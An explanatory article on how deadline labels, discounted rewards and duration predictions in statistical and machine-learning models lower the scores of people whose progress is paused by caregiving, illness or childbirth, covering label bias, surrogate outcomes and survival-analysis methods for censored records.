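# How time-to-outcome objectives penalise people with interrupted life trajectories

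## What is a time-to-outcome objective, and what counts as an interrupted life?

A time-to-outcome objective is a training target or an evaluation score that depends on how soon an event happens. For example, a public employment service might predict which jobseekers will find work within 90 days, a university might count how many students graduate on time, a lender might score borrowers by whether they repay on schedule, and a hospital might forecast how soon a patient can leave. Developers train statistical and machine-learning models on records of how long past outcomes took, then use the models to score people whose outcomes are not yet known. These records usually include the time a person takes off to look after a relative, have a child or recover from an illness, so someone who did as well as anyone else while active can end up with a poor score.

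Suppose Ana and Leah register at the same employment office on the same day. They send out equally good applications at the same pace, and each needs 70 days of searching to find a job. Ana searches without a break and gets a job on day 70. In Leah's fourth week, her father has a stroke. She stops searching for 42 days to look after him, then resumes where she left off and gets a job on day 112. The office records whether each client found work within 90 days, so it enters yes for Ana and no for Leah. A model trained on thousands of these entries will tend to give lower scores to people whose records resemble Leah's, even though she searched as well as Ana did.

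The target is the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict or maximise, here the yes or no at day 90. The horizon is the period after the start in which the office counts outcomes, here 90 days. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start to the outcome, including interruptions, which is 70 days for Ana and 112 for Leah. Active time is elapsed time minus interruptions, which is 70 days for both women.

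An interruption is a period in which a person cannot pursue the outcome, for example because of care, illness, childbirth or disability. Whether something counts depends on the outcome as well as the person. A broken leg stops a roofer from taking roofing work, but the roofer can still repay a loan if sick pay covers the instalments. A jobseeker who takes a month's holiday has a gap but not an interruption, though a list of dates would look the same for either.

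### Three forms of the objective

In the simplest form, the model estimates $T$, the number of days until the outcome, and the organisation ranks people by that estimate. The training data records 112 days for Leah and 70 for Ana. There is no cut-off, so each extra predicted day moves a person further down the list.

A deadline label reduces the duration $T$ to a yes or no. It equals 1 if $T \le H$ and 0 otherwise, where $H$ is the horizon. With a 90-day horizon, outcomes on day 1 and day 90 get the same label, and an outcome on day 91 gets the same label as one that never happens. The choice of $H$ matters a great deal, since with a horizon of 120 days both Ana and Leah would count as successes. In *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) discuss yes/no predictions at a fixed point, such as three years ahead, as one way to check a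 model for fairness. They accept that this can work if the horizon exactly matches the time when someone has to decide, but add that it generally does not.

The remaining form, used in reinforcement learning, is a reward that shrinks with delay. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, for instance which training course to offer which jobseeker. Each day of waiting multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so an outcome on day $T$ is worth $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, Ana's job is worth 0.49 and Leah's 0.32. Engineers often pick $\gamma$ for technical reasons, such as keeping the learning process stable, so the objective can favour faster outcomes even if nobody decided on a deadline.

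### Notation for records that stop early

All three forms assume that somebody eventually sees the outcome, but often nobody does, because the study ends or the person moves away. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. Sonabend and colleagues give as examples the time until a patient dies, a customer defaults on a loan or a lightbulb fails. To "survive" means that the event has not happened yet, even when the event is welcome, so a jobseeker who "survives" is still out of work.

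The event time $T$ is the time from the start to the outcome. The censoring time $C$ is the time at which observation ends. The office sees whichever comes first, so the observed time is

$$Y = \min(T, C).$$

Each record also has an event indicator $\delta$, which equals 1 if the outcome came while someone was still recording ($T \le C$) and 0 if it did not. If the office had closed Leah's file on day 80, her record would be $Y = 80$, $\delta = 0$, and we would know only that she needed more than 80 days. *survivalGPU* (2026), a paper on survival-analysis software, calls this right censoring. The set-up here follows *NeuralSurv* (2025), which applies deep learning to such data. Notation varies between papers, and Sonabend and colleagues use $T$ for the observed time.

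Two functions describe how outcomes arrive. The survival curve gives the share of people who have not yet had the outcome, plotted against time:

$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The hazard is the rate at which the outcome occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet had it:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0^+} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta t \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta t}.$$

Take 100 jobseekers, of whom 20 find work in the first month and another 20 in the second. The survival curve falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.6. The chance of finding work for those still looking, a monthly version of the hazard, is 20 in 100 in the first month and 20 in 80, or 25%, in the second. It rises although the number of new jobs stays the same, because fewer people remain. In continuous time the two functions carry the same information, since

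$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

None of these quantities accounts for a pause. Leah's $T$ is 112 whether she searched on all of those days or spent 42 of them at her father's bedside. During those 42 days, a standard calculation still counts her among the people who might find work at any moment. An analyst who wants to measure active time has to get the dates of the pause from another source.

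### How common interruptions are

Official statistics count carers, people who take leave and people who are ill, which is not quite the same as counting interruptions. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Family Resources Survey* (2026) reports that 8% of people gave informal care in 2024 to 2025, with rates of 10% among females (3.4 million) and 7% among males (2.3 million). The rate peaks between the ages of 55 and 64, at 19% of women and 14% of men.

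Other estimates are higher. The Health Foundation's *Unpaid care* (2026) puts the figure at one in six UK adults for 2023 to 2025, or 8.9 million people, with women 29% more likely than men to be carers. It notes that the true number may be higher, since some carers do not see themselves as carers. The Learning and Work Institute's *Balancing work and care* (2025) found that 14% of working-age people care for someone sick, disabled or elderly, and that 61% of those carers are women. These sources cover different populations, so their totals differ, but they all show that more women than men are carers.

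Most carers have not stopped everything else. In the DWP survey, 53% of adult carers had a job, and 21% cared for less than five hours a week, which would barely slow a job search. But 38%, roughly two million people, cared for at least 35 hours a week, the equivalent of a full-time job. Subtracting whole days of interruption from elapsed time would not account for the carers between these groups, who slow down without stopping.

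A snapshot also understates how many people have an interruption at some point in their lives. Carers Week (2025), a UK awareness campaign, reports that women have a 50% chance of having provided care by age 46, and men by age 57. These episodes are more likely to fall within a long time horizon than a short one. For example, a parent is far more likely to become ill during a degree or loan that runs for several years than during a 90-day job target.

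The *Economically Active Population Survey (EAPS)* (2026), from Spain's statistics office, INE, gives recent figures on parental leave. Among people aged 18 to 54 who had raised a child under 15, 57% of men and 56% of women had used birth leave at some point, either alone or with a leave of absence. Far more women than men had taken the longer combination of both (6.8% against 0.8%). Leave records probably miss some of the longest breaks, since a parent without a job has no leave to take.

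In other measures too, the sexes differ modestly in whether they provide care at all and much more in how much time it takes. In the Spanish survey, 36.2% of women and 30.6% of men had care duties, which there include ordinary care of one's own children. Yet among employed people with such duties, 8.3% of women had cut their working time as their main adjustment, against 0.8% of men. A 2024 survey of more than 65,000 people by the European Institute for Gender Equality found that 41% of women and 20% of men across the EU spend more than 35 hours a week on childcare, as reported in Agence Europe's *In its updated survey, European Institute for Gender Equality confirms gap* (2026). These percentages are presumably shares of those who have children to look after. A time-to-outcome objective measures duration, so counts of who has ever paused will tend to understate the difference between the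 sexes in its scores.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that tests policy ideas, reports that 91% of "returners", people going back to work after time out for care, are women. It gives neither a source nor a year, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. It is also not directly comparable with the 61% figure for working-age carers, because returners include parents who left work to raise children. The direction still fits the evidence above, as does a Spanish finding that 39.5% of unemployed women had care duties, compared with 25.2% of unemployed men. The Spanish finding bears directly on job-finding targets.

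Illness takes men and women out of work in more equal numbers than looking after home or family does. The Women's Budget Group's *Women and the Labour Market* (2024) counted 2.8 million people out of the UK workforce through long-term sickness. Of these, 1.5 million were women, a little over 200,000 more than the number of men. Among people aged 50 to 64 who were neither working nor looking for work in 2025, 44.7% gave sickness, injury or disability as the main reason, according to DWP's *Economic labour market status of individuals aged 50 and over* (2025). Looking after home or family was the main reason for 18.1% of the women in that group and 7.7% of the men. More women than men of that age are out of the labour market (30.0% against 22.0%), so about 5.4% of all women aged 50 to 64 are out of it mainly to look after home or family, about three times the share of men (1.7%).

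Disability is the most common of these circumstances and the hardest to translate into interruptions. The *Family Resources Survey* classes 27% of females, 22% of males and 23% of working-age adults as disabled. The working-age figure was 17% a decade earlier. Many disabled people work or study without a break, but others have conditions that come and go. Among disabled working-age adults, 46% report a mental health impairment and 33% report one that affects stamina, breathing or fatigue. Many of their interruptions are probably short, repeated and hard to date.

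### Rewarding the fast and helping the slow

The effect of a low score on a person depends on how the organisation uses it. Sonabend and colleagues note that hospitals short of resources may need a model to rank patients by risk, but a ranking alone does not determine who goes first. Some organisations offer a job interview, a cheaper loan or a university place to the people ranked fastest. Others offer a job coach, extra tuition or a longer course of treatment to the people ranked slowest. In both cases elapsed time is a temporal proxy, a measure of time that stands in for something else. An employer or lender treats it as a sign of ability or reliability, and a support service treats it as a sign of need.

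A third jobseeker, Marc, searches without a break and takes 100 days. He is the slowest of the three by active time, but Leah is the slowest by elapsed time. If the office can recommend either Leah or Marc to an employer and goes by elapsed time, it picks Marc, and Leah loses an opening to someone who needed 30 more days of actual searching. The same error harms Marc if the office instead has one place with a job coach for its slowest client, because it gives the place to Leah, who was searching well, rather than to Marc, who was struggling.

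Whether the coaching place is misdirected depends on the kind of help the office offers. If the office were offering respite care for Leah's father, it would have chosen the right client by using elapsed time.

Some support programmes favour people who can succeed quickly. For example, an office might fund training only for those likely to find work soon afterwards. A reward that shrinks with delay pushes a system to favour the same people. Suppose that coaching would bring anyone's job forward by 20 days. With $\gamma = 0.99$, coaching Ana raises the reward by 0.11, from $0.99^{70}$ to $0.99^{50}$, while coaching Leah raises it by only 0.07, from $0.99^{112}$ to $0.99^{92}$. Both women would gain 20 days, but a system that maximises the discounted reward would give a single coaching place to Ana.

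## How does rewarding speed turn a pause into a lower score?

Elapsed time has two parts. If $A$ is active time and $I$ is the total length of a person's interruptions, then

$$T = A + I.$$

For Leah, that is 112 = 70 + 42 days. A predicted duration, a deadline label and a discounted reward all depend only on $T$, so a day of $I$ counts against a person as much as a day of $A$.

For one person, a pause adds its length to the time taken to reach the outcome. A model works with averages over many people, so the size of the effect depends on the deadline, how common pauses are and how well the model's inputs predict them.

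### A five-month pause under different deadlines

Suppose a charity pays for places on a self-paced bookkeeping course. All the students are equally able, and while they are studying they finish at a constant rate of 0.12 a month. This means that about 11% of those still studying finish in any given month. Some students begin with a five-month pause, during which the rate is zero. The share who have finished by month $H$ is

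$$1 - e^{-0.12H} \quad \text{without a pause, and} \quad 1 - e^{-0.12(H-5)} \quad \text{with one (for } H \ge 5\text{).}$$

By month 12, 76% of students without a pause have finished, compared with 57% of those with a five-month pause. By month 36, the figures are 99% and 98%, because nearly everyone has had time to finish even with the pause.

With a 12-month deadline, a five-month pause changes the label from yes to no only for students who need between seven and 12 months of study. A student who needs six months still finishes in month 11, and one who needs 14 months would have missed the deadline anyway. The timing of the pause makes little difference. If all five months fall before the deadline, the student has seven months left to study, whenever the pause starts.

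Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of parents pause and 5% of other students do. The 12-month completion rate is then $0.70 \times 76.3 + 0.30 \times 56.8 = 70.5\%$ for parents and 75.3% for the others. The rates differ by about five points even though students in both groups are equally able and study at the same pace.

| Deadline | Finished, no pause | Finished, five-month pause | Gap due to a pause | Gap between parents and others |
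|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 51.3% | 11.3% | 40.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 12 months | 76.3% | 56.8% | 19.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 24 months | 94.4% | 89.8% | 4.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 36 months | 98.7% | 97.6% | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

The example assumes that students resume at full speed and that pausing has nothing to do with ability. If they are out of practice when they return, part of the gap comes from slower study after the break. If slower students are more likely to pause, the groups would differ even if only active time were counted. Neither possibility removes the effect of the pause itself, but both make it harder to measure in real data.

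### The same pause under a discounted reward

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the reward for finishing splits into two factors:

$$\gamma^{T} = \gamma^{A} \times \gamma^{I}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$ a month, a five-month pause multiplies the reward by $0.97^5 = 0.86$, a 14% reduction however quickly the person studies. Averaged over all possible finishing times, the reward is 0.80 for students without a pause and 0.68 for students with one. The average reward for parents is about 3.6% lower than for the others.

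A student who pauses and still finishes in time loses nothing under a deadline label, but discounting reduces the reward for every pause, and the charity cannot shrink that loss by waiting longer for results. The size of the loss depends heavily on the discount factor and the time unit it applies to. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a 150-day pause removes 78% of the reward, far more than with a factor of 0.97 per month.

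### How a model learns to predict pauses

Suppose the charity trains a model on past students' 12-month labels and uses it to choose among new applicants. Nobody knows yet who will pause. A model that minimises its prediction error will give each applicant roughly the average label of past students with the same inputs. If $p(x)$ is the share of people with inputs $x$ who pause, the score is

$$s(x) = 0.763 - 0.195\,p(x).$$

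Because ability is equal, applicants' scores differ only by their estimated chance of a pause. An applicant whose record is associated with a 50% chance of pausing scores 67%. Sex, age, a history of part-time work and past sick leave can all help predict that chance, and the model will use them as long as they reduce its error. It can do this even if no one tells it what a pause is or includes pauses in the data.

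Because the model scores people on predicted pauses, it also marks down many who never take one. Seven in ten parents study without a break and, like anyone else who does, have a 76% chance of finishing in time. But if parenthood is the model's only input, they score 70.5%. The few non-parents who pause score 75.3%, although their real chance is 57%. If the charity funds only applicants who score above 72%, it will fund every non-parent and no parents.

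If the charity deletes parenthood from the inputs but keeps part-time history, parents still score lower on average. Suppose 80% of parents and 20% of the others have worked part-time, the two groups are equal in size, and part-time work is related to pausing only through parenthood. Applicants with a part-time history then score 71.4% and those without one score 74.4%. Parents average 1.8 points below the others, so part-time history alone restores more than a third of the original gap. Adding age, sex and sick leave would restore more.

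Experiments on real datasets show the same pattern. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in training data from several public datasets. They then trained ordinary models without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered labels. In Adult, a dataset for predicting income, they changed 20% of women's positive labels. The gap between men and women in the true positive rate (the share of people with the good outcome whom the model correctly identifies) rose from 8 points to 21. In Folktables, an employment dataset in which they compared white people with everyone else, the same change left the gap at 5 points.

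Ceccon and colleagues trace the difference to how much the remaining inputs reveal about the protected attribute. To measure this, they used a second model that guesses group membership and calculated how often it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Blind guessing would score 0.5, while the model scored 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables. When they removed the most revealing inputs one by one, biased labels did less damage, so deleting enough inputs can help. But the inputs that reveal most about a person's sex or age may also be useful for judging the applicant.

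In the bookkeeping example, pauses turn about 8% of parents' positive labels negative with a 12-month deadline, a smaller share than in any of these experiments. With a six-month deadline the share is 23%, close to the 20% that did so much damage in Adult. The comparison is rough because the experiments changed labels regardless of how quickly anyone would have finished, while a pause changes only the labels of students who would otherwise have finished within five months of the deadline.

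Collecting more records from the people affected may not help either. With 20% of labels changed, Ceccon and colleagues found a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons when they left the disadvantaged group out of training. Most of those differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving anyone out. But it does suggest that adding more data with the same faulty labels doesn't solve the problem.

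### When an extra input makes the model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding an input can make a model worse at estimating the real outcome when it is trained to predict a stand-in. Developers often include every input they have because they assume a model can ignore the useless ones. The paper's example is a model that predicts arrests in order to estimate the risk of crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Living in the area therefore predicts more future arrests but, if it has little effect on behaviour itself, less future crime. Including the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

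They prove a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the recorded stand-in, $Z$ an input under consideration and $X$ the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, and

$$\operatorname{sign}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\operatorname{sign}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X),$$

then leaving $Z$ out generally gives better predictions of $Y$. In words, an input should go if, among people who are otherwise alike, it points one way for the stand-in and the other way for the thing that matters.

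Past sick leave can meet this condition if students differ in ability, contrary to the earlier assumption, and the charity also knows how long each applicant took over an earlier course. Two applicants each took ten months, but one of them was ill for three of those months. She did the same work in seven months, so her sick leave is a sign that she learns faster. If her illness is likely enough to recur, the leave is also a sign that she will finish later. A model trained on a 12-month label will then count the leave against her, and the charity would estimate her ability better by leaving it out.

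Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that more information generally helps, as the usual advice says, if the stand-in differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. Interruptions are not that kind of noise, because age, sex and health all predict them. One of the two signs involves the true outcome, which developers seldom observe, so in practice they have to make an assumption about it.

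Removing inputs can also do harm. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a risk model without race as an input underestimated the risk of Black participants. They made up 66.1% of the half ranked at highest risk, and 74.4% once race was added. One likely reason is that family history, another input, was less complete for Black participants, and including race helped the model account for the gaps. Sick leave could help in a similar way in the bookkeeping example if the target were study speed rather than the finishing date, because the model could then allow for the three months of illness in the applicant's ten-month record. Whether an input is harmful depends on what the model predicts.

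### Accurate predictions of the wrong target

Suppose the charity checks its model against the next year's results. The model predicted that 70.5% of parents would finish within 12 months, and 70.5% do. Its prediction for the other students is just as good. A larger dataset or a better algorithm would bring the scores closer to these rates, and so reproduce the gap between the two groups more accurately. The check uses the same 12-month label as the training, so it cannot show that the label counts pauses as slowness.

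Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes this as a general weakness of standard evaluation, in which a model can pass by predicting the recorded outcome accurately, even if it is invalid for the intended one. In one of her examples, the UK Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to detect benefit fraud, but the outcome it used was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. That outcome combines deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, much as $T$ combines slow progress with interruptions. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors differed systematically by characteristics including age and disability.

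Researchers call the underlying problem label bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) defines it as arising when models learn from proxies that systematically diverge from the outcomes of interest. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), the law and technology scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst made an early and influential case for examining the target itself. They point out that an employer who wants a model to find "good" employees must first turn "good" into something measurable, such as higher sales, shorter production time or longer tenure, the last two of which are measures of time. Each of these may be reasonable, but many other definitions are possible, and some will disadvantage protected groups more than others.

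This can happen even if every record is correct and nobody involved is prejudiced. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues that designers therefore need to consider the likely effect on different groups when they choose the definition. It distinguishes models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good", meaning that they accurately pick up an unequal distribution of whatever the employer is looking for. The bookkeeping model is "too good" if the charity needs people to finish within a year, but it predicts the wrong outcome if the charity wants to know who studies well.

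Barocas and Selbst made their case by argument. The best-known measurement came from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The model predicted future health-care costs because sicker patients generally cost more. But unequal access to care meant that the system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

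Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that costs and needs have a strong positive correlation, and that the researchers themselves thought the choice of cost was reasonable on some level. The model also predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem. Comparing the model's accuracy between the two groups would therefore not have revealed anything wrong.

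Cost and elapsed time are flawed measures in similar ways. Cost depends on access to care as well as need, and elapsed time depends on interruptions as well as active time. Access and interruptions vary between groups, and the model isn't trained to separate them from need and active time. Poor access made Black patients look healthier than they were, so they missed out on help, whereas a pause can make someone like Leah look more in need of help than she is.

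The health-care result comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers stated this limit themselves. The result is good evidence that a plausible target can cause a large disparity, but it doesn't show how large the disparity will be elsewhere. It also didn't involve a time target.

Later researchers have mostly looked for better targets or ways to limit the damage from a poor one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to the health-care problem using a synthetic version of the data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more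 high-need patients, defined as those who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. Choosing inputs carefully reduced the harm but didn't remove its source, because both models still had the wrong target.

The 2019 researchers could compare cost with direct measures of illness because the records contained both. An organisation that stores only start and finish dates can't make a similar comparison. To base its target on active time, it would also need the dates of interruptions.

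### Early results as a substitute for later ones

Organisations often choose a short deadline because they cannot wait for the result they care about. The charity may want to know who will eventually qualify as a bookkeeper, but use the 12-month label because it is available sooner. Statisticians call an early measurement used in place of a later outcome a surrogate. For example, cancer researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for death.

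*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate a programme's long-term effect from early results, or surrogates, such as employment and earnings. The method combines these into a prediction of the long-term outcome, then compares that prediction between people who did and did not take part. It relies on the strong assumption that, once the early results are known, whether someone took part gives no further information about the long-term outcome. In a job-training experiment in California, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than when using the nine-year data directly.

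The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeping course. A student who has not finished by month 12 has another 24 months of study available and a 94% chance of finishing in that time, with or without an earlier pause. Suppose the charity converts the 12-month labels into predictions for month 36, giving 1 to each yes, because those students have already finished, and 0.94 to each no. The predictions then average 99% for students who did not pause and 98% for those who did, which are the correct long-term rates. The early label is a usable surrogate here, and the 19-point gap appears only if the charity treats the label as the goal.

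The conversion works this well because everyone in the example is equally able. If ability varies, students who miss the deadline because of a pause will on average be faster than those who miss it without one, and more of them will finish soon afterwards. Giving every student marked "no" a single value, such as 0.94, would then underrate those who paused, but overrate those who are still paused at month 12 and may remain so for years.

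*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) examined the short-term targets that the US government set for training centres under the Job Training Partnership Act. It found that the short-run measures were weakly related to the programme's long-run impacts, and sometimes related in the wrong direction. This does not contradict the California result. The California study used a full record of early employment to compare people who received training with people who did not, whereas a performance target typically counts participants' outcomes with no estimate of how they would have fared without the training.

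Heckman and colleagues also found that centres responded to the targets, but that "cream skimming", or choosing participants who would make the centre's figures look good, produced only small efficiency gains or losses. A poor short-term measure therefore does not always do great damage to a programme as a whole. The people passed over can still lose out even when the overall effect is small, and under a 12-month target they would include students who are likely to pause. The charity could avoid most of that loss by waiting 36 months for its results, though by then it would probably have lost touch with some of the students.

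## What goes wrong when some outcomes have not been seen yet?

Suppose the bookkeeping charity follows ten students for 12 months. Five finish, in months 4, 6, 8, 9 and 11. Two stop answering messages, in months 5 and 7, and the charity doesn't know whether they finished. The other three are still studying at month 12. The charity needs a completion rate, and it also needs a label for each student before it can train a model.

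If the charity counts only the students whose finishing date it knows, the completion rate is 100% and the average time to finish is 7.6 months. Both figures are too good, because the longer a student takes, the less likely the charity is to see them finish. Counting the other five as failures gives a completion rate of 50%. That is correct for the three who are still studying, since they have missed the 12-month deadline, but it is a guess for the two who lost touch. Leaving out only those two gives five in eight, or 62.5%, but ignores that one had still not finished in month 5 and the other in month 7.

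Bouaziz, in *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis*, notes that students new to the subject often propose shortcuts like these, and shows in simulations that these shortcuts perform poorly. Wang, Dzuong and colleagues (2024) write in *Individual Fairness with Group Awareness Under Uncertainty* that research on fair machine learning has also mostly taken such shortcuts, either dropping people with unknown outcomes or ignoring the fact that their records stop early. One of their examples is a job applicant who withdraws after getting another offer, so nobody learns how the application would have ended.

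Counting lost students as failures also changes what a model learns. Anything that predicts losing touch with a student, such as a change of address or a sick parent, then predicts failure too, even if it has no effect on whether the student finishes.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each person's record for as long as it lasts. Whenever someone finishes, the analyst divides the number of finishers, $d_j$, by the number of people who were still studying and in view just beforehand, $n_j$. The estimated survival curve multiplies together the shares who did not finish:

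$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

| Month | Still studying and in view | What happens | Share not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | One finishes | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 5 | 9 | One loses touch | 0.900 |
| 6 | 8 | One finishes | 0.900 × 7/8 = 0.788 |
| 7 | 7 | One loses touch | 0.788 |
| 8 | 6 | One finishes | 0.788 × 5/6 = 0.656 |
| 9 | 5 | One finishes | 0.656 × 4/5 = 0.525 |
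| 11 | 4 | One finishes | 0.525 × 3/4 = 0.394 |
| 12 | 3 | Follow-up ends | 0.394 |

The estimated completion rate is therefore 1 − 0.394, or 61%. The curve also shows speed better than the average time among finishers does. The area under it up to month 12 is 9.5, so the average student spends about that many of the first 12 months unfinished.

The 61% includes a guess about the two students who lost touch. *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (Tichy, 2025) shows that the estimate is an average over everyone, in which each person who lost touch is given the results of those still followed after that point. The student who lost touch in month 5 counts as 0.56 of a finisher, because those still followed after month 5 had an estimated 56% chance of finishing by month 12. The student who lost touch in month 7 counts as 0.50. Adding the five known finishers gives 6.06 out of ten,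 the same 61%.

### When people leave for a reason

The guess is reasonable if the two students lost touch for reasons unrelated to their progress, such as a changed phone number. It may fail if they left to care for someone. Suppose each stopped studying for five months and then resumed at the rate used earlier, 0.12 a month. The student who left in month 5 would return in month 10 and have a 21% chance of finishing by month 12. The student who left in month 7 would only be returning in month 12. The expected completion rate is then 52%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is nine percentage points too high.

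This is informative censoring, where the reasons for losing contact are related to when the outcome would have happened. It can make the estimate too high or too low. If both students had moved to another college and qualified there within the year, the true rate would be 70%, and the estimate of 61% would be too low.

Without an assumption about why people left, the ten records give only a range for the share of students who finished in time. The rate is 50% if neither lost student finished in time and 70% if both did. The width of this range always equals the share of people lost before the deadline, so the range is most useful when few people are missing.

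Comparing groups is harder still. Suppose the charity follows 100 parents, of whom 50 finish within a year and 20 lose touch, and 100 other students, of whom 60 finish and five lose touch. The parents' true completion rate is between 50% and 70%, and the other students' is between 60% and 65%, so the parents could be anywhere from 15 percentage points behind to ten ahead.

Both of the usual ways of handling unknown outcomes can bias comparisons between groups. Counting lost people as failures makes the group that loses touch more often look worse. If that group's members drop out because caregiving or illness slows them down, the Kaplan–Meier estimate makes the group look better than it is. That might spare them a low score, but it would also hide the effect of their interruptions from anyone deciding whether to extend a deadline or pay for support.

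### Why the records cannot settle the question

An analyst cannot test for informative censoring by looking for a relationship between the outcome time $T$ and the censoring time $C$, because no record contains both. For a student who finished, the charity doesn't know when it would otherwise have lost touch with her, and for a student it lost touch with, it doesn't know when she finished, if she did.

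Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that more data cannot solve this. Whatever the true relationship between the two times, there is a model in which they are independent that produces exactly the same records. His example concerns two causes of death, but it works equally well with finishing a course as one event and losing touch as the other. With one choice of his numbers, the chance that a student is both unfinished at time $t$ and would still be in touch at time $c$ is

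$$P(T > t,\, C > c) = \exp(-0.1t - 0.2c - 0.02tc).$$

The last term means that students who would take longer to finish tend to lose touch sooner. Setting $c = 0$ shows that 63% of students would finish by time 10. An analyst who assumes that finishing and losing touch are independent will calculate 86%, no matter how many students there are, and the resulting model will fit the records perfectly. Tsiatis warned researchers not to treat such a fit as confirmation of independence.

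The problem affects national statistics too. In 2000, the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer was about the same as in the early 1970s, while the rate from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* points out that the two diseases probably have related causes. If the people saved by better heart care were also unusually likely to get cancer, their survival could have masked progress against cancer. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (2024) calls the assumption that such events are independent "untestable and unjustifiable".

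Finding the people who left can settle the question. HIV treatment programmes in sub-Saharan Africa have done this on a large scale. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients and patients lost to follow-up* (2018) describes a survey in four provinces of Zambia, where clinics had lost touch with 17% of patients. Staff tried to trace a sample of 2,892 of them and established whether the person was alive or dead in 75% of cases. Including these findings raised the estimate of deaths within two years from 1.9% to 7.0%.

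In a smaller study of 410 patients, *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (2008), tracing showed that 40 of the 68 patients recorded as lost had died. This raised the number of known deaths from 29 to 69, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival fell significantly. Half of those 40 patients had died within 47 days of starting treatment. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* estimated that, in five programmes with 15,915 patients, the death rate was six to 23 times higher among lost patients than among those who stayed in care.

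The difference is sometimes smaller, and sometimes reversed. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy in southern Africa* (2024) used two separate groups of young patients. In one, staff traced lost patients across five countries and found that 13.4% had died, compared with 12.6% of those still in care. In the other, researchers linked lost patients to health records in South Africa's Western Cape and found lower mortality among them than among those in care. An organisation therefore can't assume that a correction from elsewhere will fit.

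These studies measured deaths, so they are little help in estimating how many lost students or jobseekers succeed. But they give direct evidence that illness can both remove people from the records and change their outcomes. The charity could check for a similar link among its own students by phoning even a random sample of those it had lost contact with.

### Giving more weight to people who resemble the lost

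Records sometimes show who is likely to leave, even if they don't show what happened afterwards. Inverse probability of censoring weighting uses this information to give observed cases more weight when similar cases were likely to leave before their outcomes were recorded.

Let $X$ be the characteristics the charity has recorded, such as whether a student has care duties, and let

$$G(t \mid x) = P(C \ge t \mid X = x)$$

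be the chance that someone with characteristics $x$ is still in view at time $t$. Each finish that the charity sees gets a weight of $1/G$, calculated at the time of the finish. If only one in four similar students would still have been in view, the finish counts as four. Using the observed time $Y$ and event indicator $\delta$ defined earlier, the average weighted count of finishes by time $t$ is

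$$E\left[\frac{\delta\,\mathbf 1(Y \le t)}{G(Y \mid X)}\right] = E\left[\mathbf 1(T \le t)\,\frac{P(C \ge T \mid T, X)}{G(T \mid X)}\right] = P(T \le t).$$

Here $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first step replaces $\delta$ with the chance of seeing the finish. If students with the same characteristics lose touch for reasons unrelated to their finishing times, that chance equals $G(T \mid X)$, so the fraction is 1 and the true completion rate remains. *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and several ways of turning it into a survival curve.

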